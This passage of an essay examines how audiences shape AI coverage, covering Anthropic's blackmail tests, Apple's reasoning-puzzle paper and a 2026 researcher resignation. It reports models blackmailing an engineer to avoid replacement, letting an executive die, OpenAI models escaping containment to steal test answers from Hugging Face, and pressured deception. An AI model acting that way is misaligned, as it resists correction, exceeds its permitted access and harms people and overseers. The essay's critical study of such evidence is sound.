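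Patel's podcast is a partial contrast. It has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, compared with TBPN's 74,000 at the time of its sale. Columbia Journalism Review finds in it a "wide-eyed wonder" at the technology, but Patel has interviewed people who reject his audience's usual assumptions. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer who doubts that language models will lead to human-like intelligence.

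In June 2025 Patel published an essay titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. He argued that models were less useful than they seemed because they could not learn on the job as an employee does. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Neither date has arrived. He still expected AI to transform the world, so his listeners only had to accept that it would take longer. He also has a stake in AI through his investment in Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. Unlike many boosters, he attached dates to claims his audience might have found disappointing.

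### Checking the boosters

Zitron complained that journalists hold sceptics to a higher standard than boosters. It is fair, then, to check boosters' statements as Luu checked Zitron's, starting with whether they can be tested. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He gave no date for either outcome, so his claim is as hard to test as an undated prediction that the AI bubble will burst.

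Sacks's claims were easier to test. In August 2025, when he was also the White House's adviser on AI, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people warning about AI risk had expected one model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that the best models performed at similar levels and the companies kept overtaking one another. He was right about the competition, which has continued. But he declared the warnings wrong too early, because *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, had placed the rapid self-improvement in 2027. DeepMind's chief has since credited some of his lab's progress to AI's self-improvement, though that does not prove the warnings right.

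The clearest error came from Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president. In October 2025 he announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are still open. Bloom replied that Weil's claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he knew of no paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post within days.

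The word "found" may have caused the confusion, because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published work. Searching decades of mathematics for a forgotten proof is useful, but it's a different ability from producing one. Weil worked for the company that sold the model, and many of his followers would have welcomed the news, so he had two reasons to prefer the more exciting reading, that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Neither shows that he knew this was false, since people may not check an answer they like, as with Zitron's spreadsheet.

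The correction came quickly because Bloom knew the status of each problem and could show that the claim was wrong, and because Weil's post reached mathematicians as well as enthusiasts. Few claims on TBPN or All-In reach such an expert audience. There is also no equivalent of Bloom's list for checking, for example, a prediction that AI regulation will make America lose its lead over China.

OpenAI's models later solved many open problems in 2026. By the company's own count, its October release alone contained full solutions to about 234. These results do not make Weil's claim true, just as a crash in 2027 would not make Zitron's prediction of one by the middle of 2026 correct. But anyone who concluded from Weil's mistake that AI could not do original mathematics was wrong within a year. This time, OpenAI also published computer-checked proofs with many of the results, so mathematicians did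 not have to rely on an executive's description of those results.

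## Two research papers of June 2025 and the audiences that took them up

Most research from AI companies reaches the public only as a summary in a headline, newsletter or social media post. Two papers from June 2025 spread this way. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment", in which AI models in a fictional office often resorted to blackmail, suited people who fear AI. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suited people who think AI is overhyped, because it found that models designed to reason failed at simple puzzles once the puzzles grew large.

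### Blackmail in an invented office

The blackmail story began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, a document in which a lab reports how it tested a new model. In one test, Anthropic had the model work as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

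The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and did so more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

The researchers had built the scenario to draw out this behaviour by giving the model only two options, to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Anthropic noted that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and did not think its concerns about the model amounted to a major new risk.

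The 84% blackmail rate applies only inside the test scenario, so blackmail could still be rare overall. If one office task in a million put a model in this position, there would be fewer than one blackmail attempt per million tasks. The real risk depends on how often such situations arise, which the test could not measure.

Anthropic's June paper extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported for Fortune that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan called DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* gave 12% for Meta's Llama 4, so the models differed much more than Fortune's readers would have thought.

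In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. Most of the models would cancel the emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". It also acknowledged that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that placing important facts close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses every detail because each seems to be there for a reason.

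Other results were harder to dismiss as products of the set-up. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Models also behaved worse when their reasoning treated the situation as real, which suggests that a test might understate the problem if a model can recognise it as a test. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the similar behaviour of different companies' models was a sign of "a more fundamental risk". The results are good evidence that the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because every model was tested in the same sort of scenario, built to provoke that behaviour.

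### Failure at eight discs

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The answers to standard mathematics tests may be in a model's training data, so the researchers instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 127 for seven and 255 for eight. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be near a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

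The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, giving each one 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and both failed almost every time beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, got just under 80% right with seven, and almost never succeeded with eight.

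Two further results seemed odd. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also acknowledged that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

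### Output limits and an impossible crossing

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credited mostly to Claude Opus. One of his objections was that the models may have run out of space. A model can write only a limited number of tokens, or fragments of words, and he estimated that each move takes about ten. The table applies his estimate to Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens, counting only the final list of moves.

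| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The limit makes the largest puzzles impossible, but it cannot explain why the models failed at eight discs. Lawsen conceded this in a corrected version and argued instead that the models were stopping before they reached the limit.

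Lawrence Chan found some support for this idea when he repeated part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct procedure, and then give a wrong answer without working it out. This explains the shrinking amount of reasoning more simply than a limit on the model's ability to think does. But it doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where, according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move usually came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

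Errors might also add up, since one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. But if errors were equally likely at every move, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with seven discs should succeed about 64% of the time with eight, which takes roughly twice as many moves. Claude's success rate fell more sharply than that, which suggests that something else also went wrong.

Lawsen's other main objection was correct. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops those cases, along with towers of more than 12 discs. Apple's researchers replied that the models mostly failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves.

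Chan then found that the models did much better with three pairs when the puzzle had one of its traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals". This helps Apple's case because it suggests that the models partly remembered the answer.

The deepest disagreement is over what the puzzles measure. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc tower, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers compared this to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Chan replied that he too would make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, and would write a program instead.

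These objections do not refute Apple's narrow finding that reasoning models in early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools. That is a serious weakness in models that people might trust with long tasks, but it does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

### From the papers to the headlines

Some of the simplification started with the researchers. Apple's team called their paper "The Illusion of Thinking", a title that Willison thought had attracted the "LLMs are over-hyped junk" crowd (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots). On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at the company, wrote on X, "We see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given". The BBC quoted the post in *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*.

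The BBC's headline describes the test result accurately but omits that it came from a test. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also omits this. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaced the fictional engineer with the model's creators. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* added the 84% figure to its headline.

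Other headlines made the danger more personal. Entrepreneur presented an experimental result as a forecast about the reader in its headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down*. Live Science warned in its headline that a threatened chatbot would "let you die". Fox 5 NY used the most extreme scenario in *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. The table compares these seven headlines with their articles.

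| Outlet | Missing from the headline | Included in the article |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Fictional company; only two options | Both, and Anthropic's remark that such actions were rare |
| Axios | Fictional setting | Fictional emails |
| Ynetnews | Fictional setting | Fictional company |
| PC Gamer | Conditions behind the 84% | The scenario, and a warning that the figure "requires context" |
| Entrepreneur | Fictional setting | Fictional company |
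| Live Science | Fictional emails; choice between failure and harm | Both, and the possible "Chekhov's gun" effect |
| Fox 5 NY | Simulated setting | Controlled experiments in simulated workplaces |

All seven articles gave at least some of the missing conditions, so the reporters evidently knew about them. But only people who opened the articles could learn that nobody had really faced blackmail. Lack of space is a poor excuse, since Notebookcheck, a site that reviews computers, included "when trapped in a self-preservation dilemma" in its summary. The headline of Urbain (2025), *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a story by the news agency AFP that Fortune also ran, ended "during stress-testing scenarios". But in the caption beneath it, Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", as if the engineer existed.

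The AI newsletter Superintelligence called the study a "turning point" and told subscribers that the findings applied to "actual systems currently in use". The models were in use, but the study tested them in an invented situation. Nolan was more careful in Fortune, explaining that current models were not in a position to act out these scenarios, though future ones could be.

The headlines also left out results that may have been more important. Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings were about obedience, because early versions of the model would readily plan terrorist attacks when told to. It believed that further training had largely fixed this before release. Editors may have chosen the machine that schemes to save itself because it is a more familiar villain than one that does whatever it is told.

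News headlines about Apple's paper followed a similar pattern. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) took its most dramatic phrase from the paper's summary but omitted that the problems were puzzles. Shannon Molloy's *‘Complete collapse’* (2025) went further. According to its headline, the "bombshell report" indicated "your job is probably safe – for now". Apple's researchers had not tested AI on job tasks, and they warned that their puzzles might not represent real-world problems.

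A taste for bad news could explain most of the headlines at general outlets, since "blackmail" and "collapse" are the kind of negative words that raised clicks in Upworthy's tests. It explains Molloy's headline less well, because that headline is good news for anyone afraid of losing work to AI. Shared beliefs are easier to see in newsletters that take a side. For example, Cybernetic Forests' *Complete Accuracy Collapse* opened by telling subscribers that the paper "proves what I've discussed before".

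### Marcus's most popular post

Gary Marcus saw the Apple paper as support for an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks perform poorly on problems unlike those in their training data. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he called the paper "pretty devastating". He thought the chances of models like Claude reaching AGI were "truly remote" if they could not solve a puzzle that a computer program had solved in 1957.

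The newsletter writer M.G. Siegler noticed that the post is more careful than its title. Marcus conceded that the argument had a weakness, because many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers to do what people do badly, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He also expected language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least another decade.

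The Guardian then published an adaptation by Marcus under the headline *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. In his newsletter, Marcus had written that a bright and patient seven-year-old could learn the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But the models could also solve small towers, and they failed at a size where, by his account, many adults fail too. The headline therefore leads readers to compare a child solving a small tower with a machine attempting a large one.

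Marcus reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people had read the first post, a record for his newsletter. A Guardian editor told him that readers had spent unusually long on the adaptation. In a third post on the subject, *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that about 90,000 people had read "Seven replies".

This is strong encouragement to write more of the same, but it isn't evidence of audience capture, because Marcus had held this view for more than two decades before the paper. The attention could still have influenced how much he wrote about it. He engaged with the objections more than a writer who only wanted applause would need to. He agreed that Apple should have dealt with the output limit, but correctly pointed out that the limit could not explain failure at eight discs.

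### Reading the unwelcome paper

Chan published his critique on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe and expect rapid progress. He called Apple's work "sloppy" and its claims overstated, but considered the paper no worse than the average conference submission. He was more critical of people who had promoted it because it "fit their narrative". His critique deserved attention because he had rerun some of the tests and read the models' outputs.

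He mainly complained that Apple had overlooked dull explanations for a striking result. The same complaint applies to the blackmail tests. A model that reads about an affair, learns that it will soon be replaced, and has instructions to think about its goals may just be continuing the story it was given. Anthropic had raised a version of this objection itself, which is one reason its paper was easier to defend than the first version of Apple's. But people who share Chan's worries had less reason to look for that objection.

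People could doubt the blackmail study without dismissing it. Amy Alexander, a professor of computing at the University of California, San Diego, told Live Science that its presentation "might seem contrived or hyperbolic", but that the risks were real. Kevin Quirk, who runs a company that helps businesses adopt AI, said that companies use models under much stricter controls and wanted tests in realistic conditions. The results are also compatible with Marcus's position. His post on the Apple paper implied that AI would be hard to make safe without first making it reliable, and a model that blackmails someone because of a few emails is unreliable.

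Lawsen's comment became popular with people who disliked Apple's conclusion because of its title, its co-author and its promise of a rebuttal. Lawsen then admitted that he had intended "obvious satire", in an essay quoted in Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025). Marcus told his readers that the rebuttal was an "error-ridden joke". The comment did contain errors, some of which Lawsen corrected, but it was right about the impossible river crossing, which Apple removed. Each audience heard only part of this, and readers who trusted either side's verdict would have had no reason to check.

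### By late 2026

Later models still make harmful choices in tests. Katte (2026), in *Anthropic Says One Of Its Claude Models Was Pressured To Lie*, reported in April that Anthropic's researchers had studied the inner workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that pressure could still lead it to deceive, cheat and blackmail. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described a hacking challenge set by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which another Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. That model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so this result also depends on unusual conditions.

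The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more serious evidence, because OpenAI's experimental model attacked a real company. Readers can no longer dismiss harmful behaviour by AI models as confined to fictional office scenarios. But the break-in does not justify a 2025 headline warning people that their chatbot would probably blackmail them.

Later events have counted against the broad reading of the Apple paper. In June 2025 Marcus approvingly quoted an engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems". Sixteen months later OpenAI released its solutions to open problems in mathematics. The solutions show that a model's failure to execute a long routine was a poor guide to whether it could find a proof. They don't prove that a model can now write out 255 moves without a mistake, since that is a different skill.

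When critics pointed out that models could solve Apple's puzzles by writing code, Marcus called this a "huge win" for combining neural networks with formal, rule-based methods. He could respond with the same argument about mathematical AI that uses such methods. Even if he is right, readers who concluded from his headline that language models might be finished would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

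### What readers of one paper got wrong

Researchers had supplied both the secret and the motive for the blackmail. Someone who saw only the headlines in 2025 might have thought a model came up with the plot during ordinary work, and could easily have overestimated the danger of the chatbot on their own computer. But they would have been right that models from several leading companies could resort to blackmail.

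Someone who saw only the Apple headlines would have been right that the reasoning models of the day were unreliable on long tasks, but might have mistaken that weakness for a permanent limit. A worker who relaxed because of Molloy's headline could have lost more by this mistake than a nervous chatbot user lost by the other mistake.

The two papers are consistent. Blackmail takes one email, while the eight-disc tower takes 255 correct moves in a row, so the same model can manage the blackmail and fail the puzzle. This would not be obvious to someone who saw both sets of headlines, which together made AI look both cunning and stupid. Because both sets left out the test conditions, even Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader would have learned little from the headlines alone, and would have learned more by reading one article to the end.

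## The resignation of Jacob Coxon in September 2026, told to different audiences

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Broadcasters, business magazines, investors' podcasts and newsletters of every political leaning explained the same few statements to their audiences. They worked from the same material in the same few weeks, so the differences between their accounts probably come from the outlets rather than the news.

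### What the insiders disclosed

Alarm had been building since 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and stole them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on that narrow goal.

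The break-in is the best evidence in the affair. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before, and OpenAI asked outside researchers to assess what its models had done. The break-in proves that models can escape a lab's containment and do something that would be a crime if a person did it, but not that they would try to kill anyone.

Coxon offered testimony but released no documents. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure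 to race would make companies cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried.

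These replies come from insiders, so they are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure.

Little of this was new. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed earlier estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

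### Why people listened this time

Better-known researchers had left the same companies with similar warnings, but far fewer people had noticed. The table uses figures from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

| Resignation | Company | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
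| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 150 million in two days |

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the most important reason was that "fear sells". But Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" reached only about a million people, so fear alone can't explain the difference. Lambert also thought Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg", and other writers described the conditions behind it. Forlini thought the break-in had given people a concrete example of AI misbehaving. Lichtenberg noted that opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March, just as Sharma was leaving.

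The audience had changed more than the message, which suggests that demand mattered. But Coxon had advantages that people who left earlier lacked, including public support from Hubinger. According to Gizmodo, he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. He had no following, however. The post was his first on X, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, so audience capture cannot explain why he wrote it.

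Coxon's warning may also have spread further because it was already popular. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used the term "availability cascade" for the process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so Coxon's 150 million views don't make his warning any more credible than Sharma's.

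### Newsrooms with a general audience

General news outlets mostly treated both events as frightening. The German broadcaster DW covered the break-in under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's post does not use the word "rogue", which suggests a machine that rejected its orders. OpenAI instead described models that pursued their assigned test much too single-mindedly, which may be no less dangerous.

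When Coxon resigned, PBS News Hour opened its programme by saying that concerns about AI had "erupted across the tech world". CBS News quoted his most frightening words in its headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, and his comparison with *The Terminator* in the summary below. CBS is funded by advertising and PBS largely by donations and sponsors, so a need for clicks is not the only explanation for the prominence they gave the story. A warning that tens of millions of people had read and a senior colleague had endorsed was news by ordinary standards. Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, said in the first sentence that Coxon was echoing existing concerns.

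In the business magazine Fortune, Nolan reported the resignation, Lichtenberg asked why it had spread, and Forlini complained that it was too vague to act on, since Coxon had named no project to stop and proposed no law. Forlini quoted two other journalists, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who agreed that he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. She still wanted to hear from credible insiders, and she gave Coxon credit for leaving before his Anthropic shares vested. Fortune alone published much of the range of opinion that, under the theory of slant, would be spread across several magazines.

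Ben Goertzel, who has worked toward human-level AI for decades, accused the press of a different omission. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had links to effective altruism before he joined an AI lab. The movement tries to do as much good as possible, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Goertzel's evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a scholarship from one of the movement's main donors, though he calls the exact amount of the scholarship "online gossip".

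If Goertzel is right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he worked at a lab, and readers who thought his work as an engineer had changed his mind would want to know that. But Goertzel goes beyond his evidence in describing the resignation as part of an organised group's media strategy. The newspaper exclusive shows that Coxon wanted attention, but not that anyone directed him. Goertzel himself thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

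### All-In suspects a plot

Three days after the post, All-In released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" A psyop is a covert operation to manipulate opinion. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Sacks calling the warning "all just vibes" and asking what new evidence Coxon had brought. Palihapitiya wondered about "the game theory on the psyop", and Calacanis asked whether Coxon was "a rogue agent". Sacks thought the groups behind the alarm wanted to create a federal department of AI.

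Sacks's question about evidence was fair, and Forlini had asked a similar one. But the hosts held their own theory to a lower standard. In the remarks that Columbia Journalism Review quotes, they suggest a motive for a plot but offer no evidence that there was one. They also don't explain why the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which has a lot to lose from regulation, would have joined it.

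The theory suited listeners who build AI companies or invest in them. All-In carries no advertising, but its website promotes events, a summit and a brand of tequila, so loyal listeners still bring in some money. *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a phrase from a later episode about America's "bottom half of non-equity holders". The phrase hints that the hosts see equity holders as their own side.

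But the hosts had taken this line long before Coxon resigned. The notes to a 2025 episode, All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, listed a discussion of the "AI Doomer Ecosystem" and its "astroturfing" (campaigns that pretend to have grassroots support). That November, Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The episode about Coxon is therefore poor evidence that listeners changed the hosts' minds. The hosts' convictions, their investments and reader selection explain the episode at least as well.

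In July, TBPN and Patel's podcast had also spent little time on the public's fears about the break-in. Patel explained how the AI agents had turned an internal system into a message board, which taught curious viewers more about the technology than most news reports could, but his explanation didn't cover who should be legally responsible. By September, according to Columbia Journalism Review, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

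Some conservative outlets shared All-In's suspicion. PJ Media, which sells memberships to conservative readers, published *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (Pinsker, 2026), a column on the "AI doomerism psyop". The Daily Wire read Coxon's warning as a pitch for regulation. But Fox News interviewed Coxon, and Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

### Critics who blamed the industry

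Several critics of the technology industry also dismissed the warning, but they thought the industry was behind it. Karl Bode opened *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, with a request for paid subscriptions, which he said help "keep the lights on". He then argued that tech companies had persuaded the press to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". In his view, the alarm helps the companies exaggerate their software's abilities, win laws that protect them from competitors and distract the public from corruption. He argued that it also lets newsrooms chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

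Bode was right that Coxon had provided little evidence, but he misdescribed the warning. He wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient, slipped its leash" and was already improving itself. Coxon had written about what AI could do by the end of the decade, and his argument doesn't depend on sentience. OpenAI had in fact reported in July that its models had escaped their test environment.

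Bode also gave his readers an incomplete account of Coxon's finances. He told them that Coxon had spoken out only after making "a small fortune", but not that he had given up his Anthropic shares two months before they vested. An account that mentioned only the forfeited shares would also have been incomplete, because Axios reported that Coxon still held equity in OpenAI.

Bode added that nothing had changed and nobody was slowing down. But two weeks earlier, Nolan had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Bode's cynicism had some basis, though, because Nolan had also reported that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

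Jeff Jarvis, a journalism scholar, wanted reporters to investigate the philosophies of AI executives instead of accepting their claims of "suprahuman power". Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, summarised Jarvis's essay and judged it overstated, crude and too long, but "not wrong". In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), published on the French site Arrêt sur images, Prévost argued that journalism had failed and that its failure had delighted the industry. The site's subscribers pay for press criticism, so this verdict was likely to please them, though it could still be correct.

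### Writers who took the warning seriously

Not everyone on the left thought the industry had staged the alarm. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), published by the left-wing British site Novara Media, reported it without scorn. Coxon had written of the end of this decade, which is sooner than the headline's "within a decade". Public Citizen, an American consumer group, issued a statement called *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. The phrase "safety failures" presented an unfamiliar danger as a familiar kind of corporate misconduct to supporters who already distrust big companies.

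The British commentator Andrew Doyle had to persuade readers who might dismiss any talk of doom. He conceded that people were tired of "climate alarmists", then argued that AI researchers with strong credentials were different. Coxon took a similar approach on Fox News, where, according to Bode, he agreed with President Trump that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming. Coxon may believe this, but the remark would also have helped him with Fox's viewers, and it made him less credible to Bode.

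Jack Hopkins told his newsletter subscribers that Coxon "blew a hole in the side of the AI industry" and that "Nobody at Anthropic denied it." The second remark, in Hopkins (2026), *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, is accurate about the fear of extinction, but a hasty reader might think Anthropic's staff had also accepted the charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger had written that he believed the company was "trying its best", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

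### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 to describe critics who turn a company's boasts into warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) instead applies the term to companies' warnings about their own products. The essay first appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a British campaign against AI's harms. Jones argues that such warnings advertise the technology's power and invite regulations that small rivals cannot afford, though he accepts that AI could help build bioweapons or attack infrastructure.

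The timing supports his suspicion, since Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Axios found that many people read Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* noted that fossil fuel companies hid the harm they caused, while AI companies publicise theirs, and suspected that both wanted a higher share price. But the comparison also poses a problem for the theory, because fossil fuel companies presumably hid the harm because they feared the truth would lose them money.

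Some of the audience saw a scandal rather than a sales pitch. The computer scientist Cal Newport headlined his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had estimated a danger, not threatened anyone, but the anger his estimate provoked would make it a risky advertisement. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for communications professionals, treated the episode as a case of a company losing control of its story.

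Coxon's conduct also fits the marketing theory badly. He told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he accused OpenAI too, and he urged researchers at the labs, whom companies compete fiercely to employ, to "call for different conditions". Anthropic would also have to describe its risks to investors before selling shares, and a senior scientist's statement that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence is unlikely to have made that easier.

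In an invented example, warnings about AI risk convince investors that Anthropic's models are powerful and raise a $2 trillion valuation by 1%, or $20 billion. Strict regulation would halve the company's value, a loss of $1 trillion. If the warnings make such regulation two percentage points more likely, the expected loss is also $20 billion, and the company gains nothing from using them as marketing.

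The political response suggests this cost is real. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was preparing a briefing for other senators. After the break-in, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. The burden would fall on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, not on small rivals, which is the opposite of what Jones's argument about regulation predicts.

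Warnings from insiders were only part of the reason for these restrictions. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Lichtenberg reports that in the first quarter of 2026, long before Coxon's post, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion. Many of the opponents were worried about their electricity bills.

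Extinction warnings can make AI look powerful even if nobody intends them as marketing, and some investors may well have concluded from them that it is. The claim that Anthropic planned the alarm has much less support. Strong evidence for it would include internal messages encouraging staff to frighten the public, or a pattern of executives issuing warnings in public while privately lobbying against every rule that would reduce the danger.

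### One verdict, two enemies

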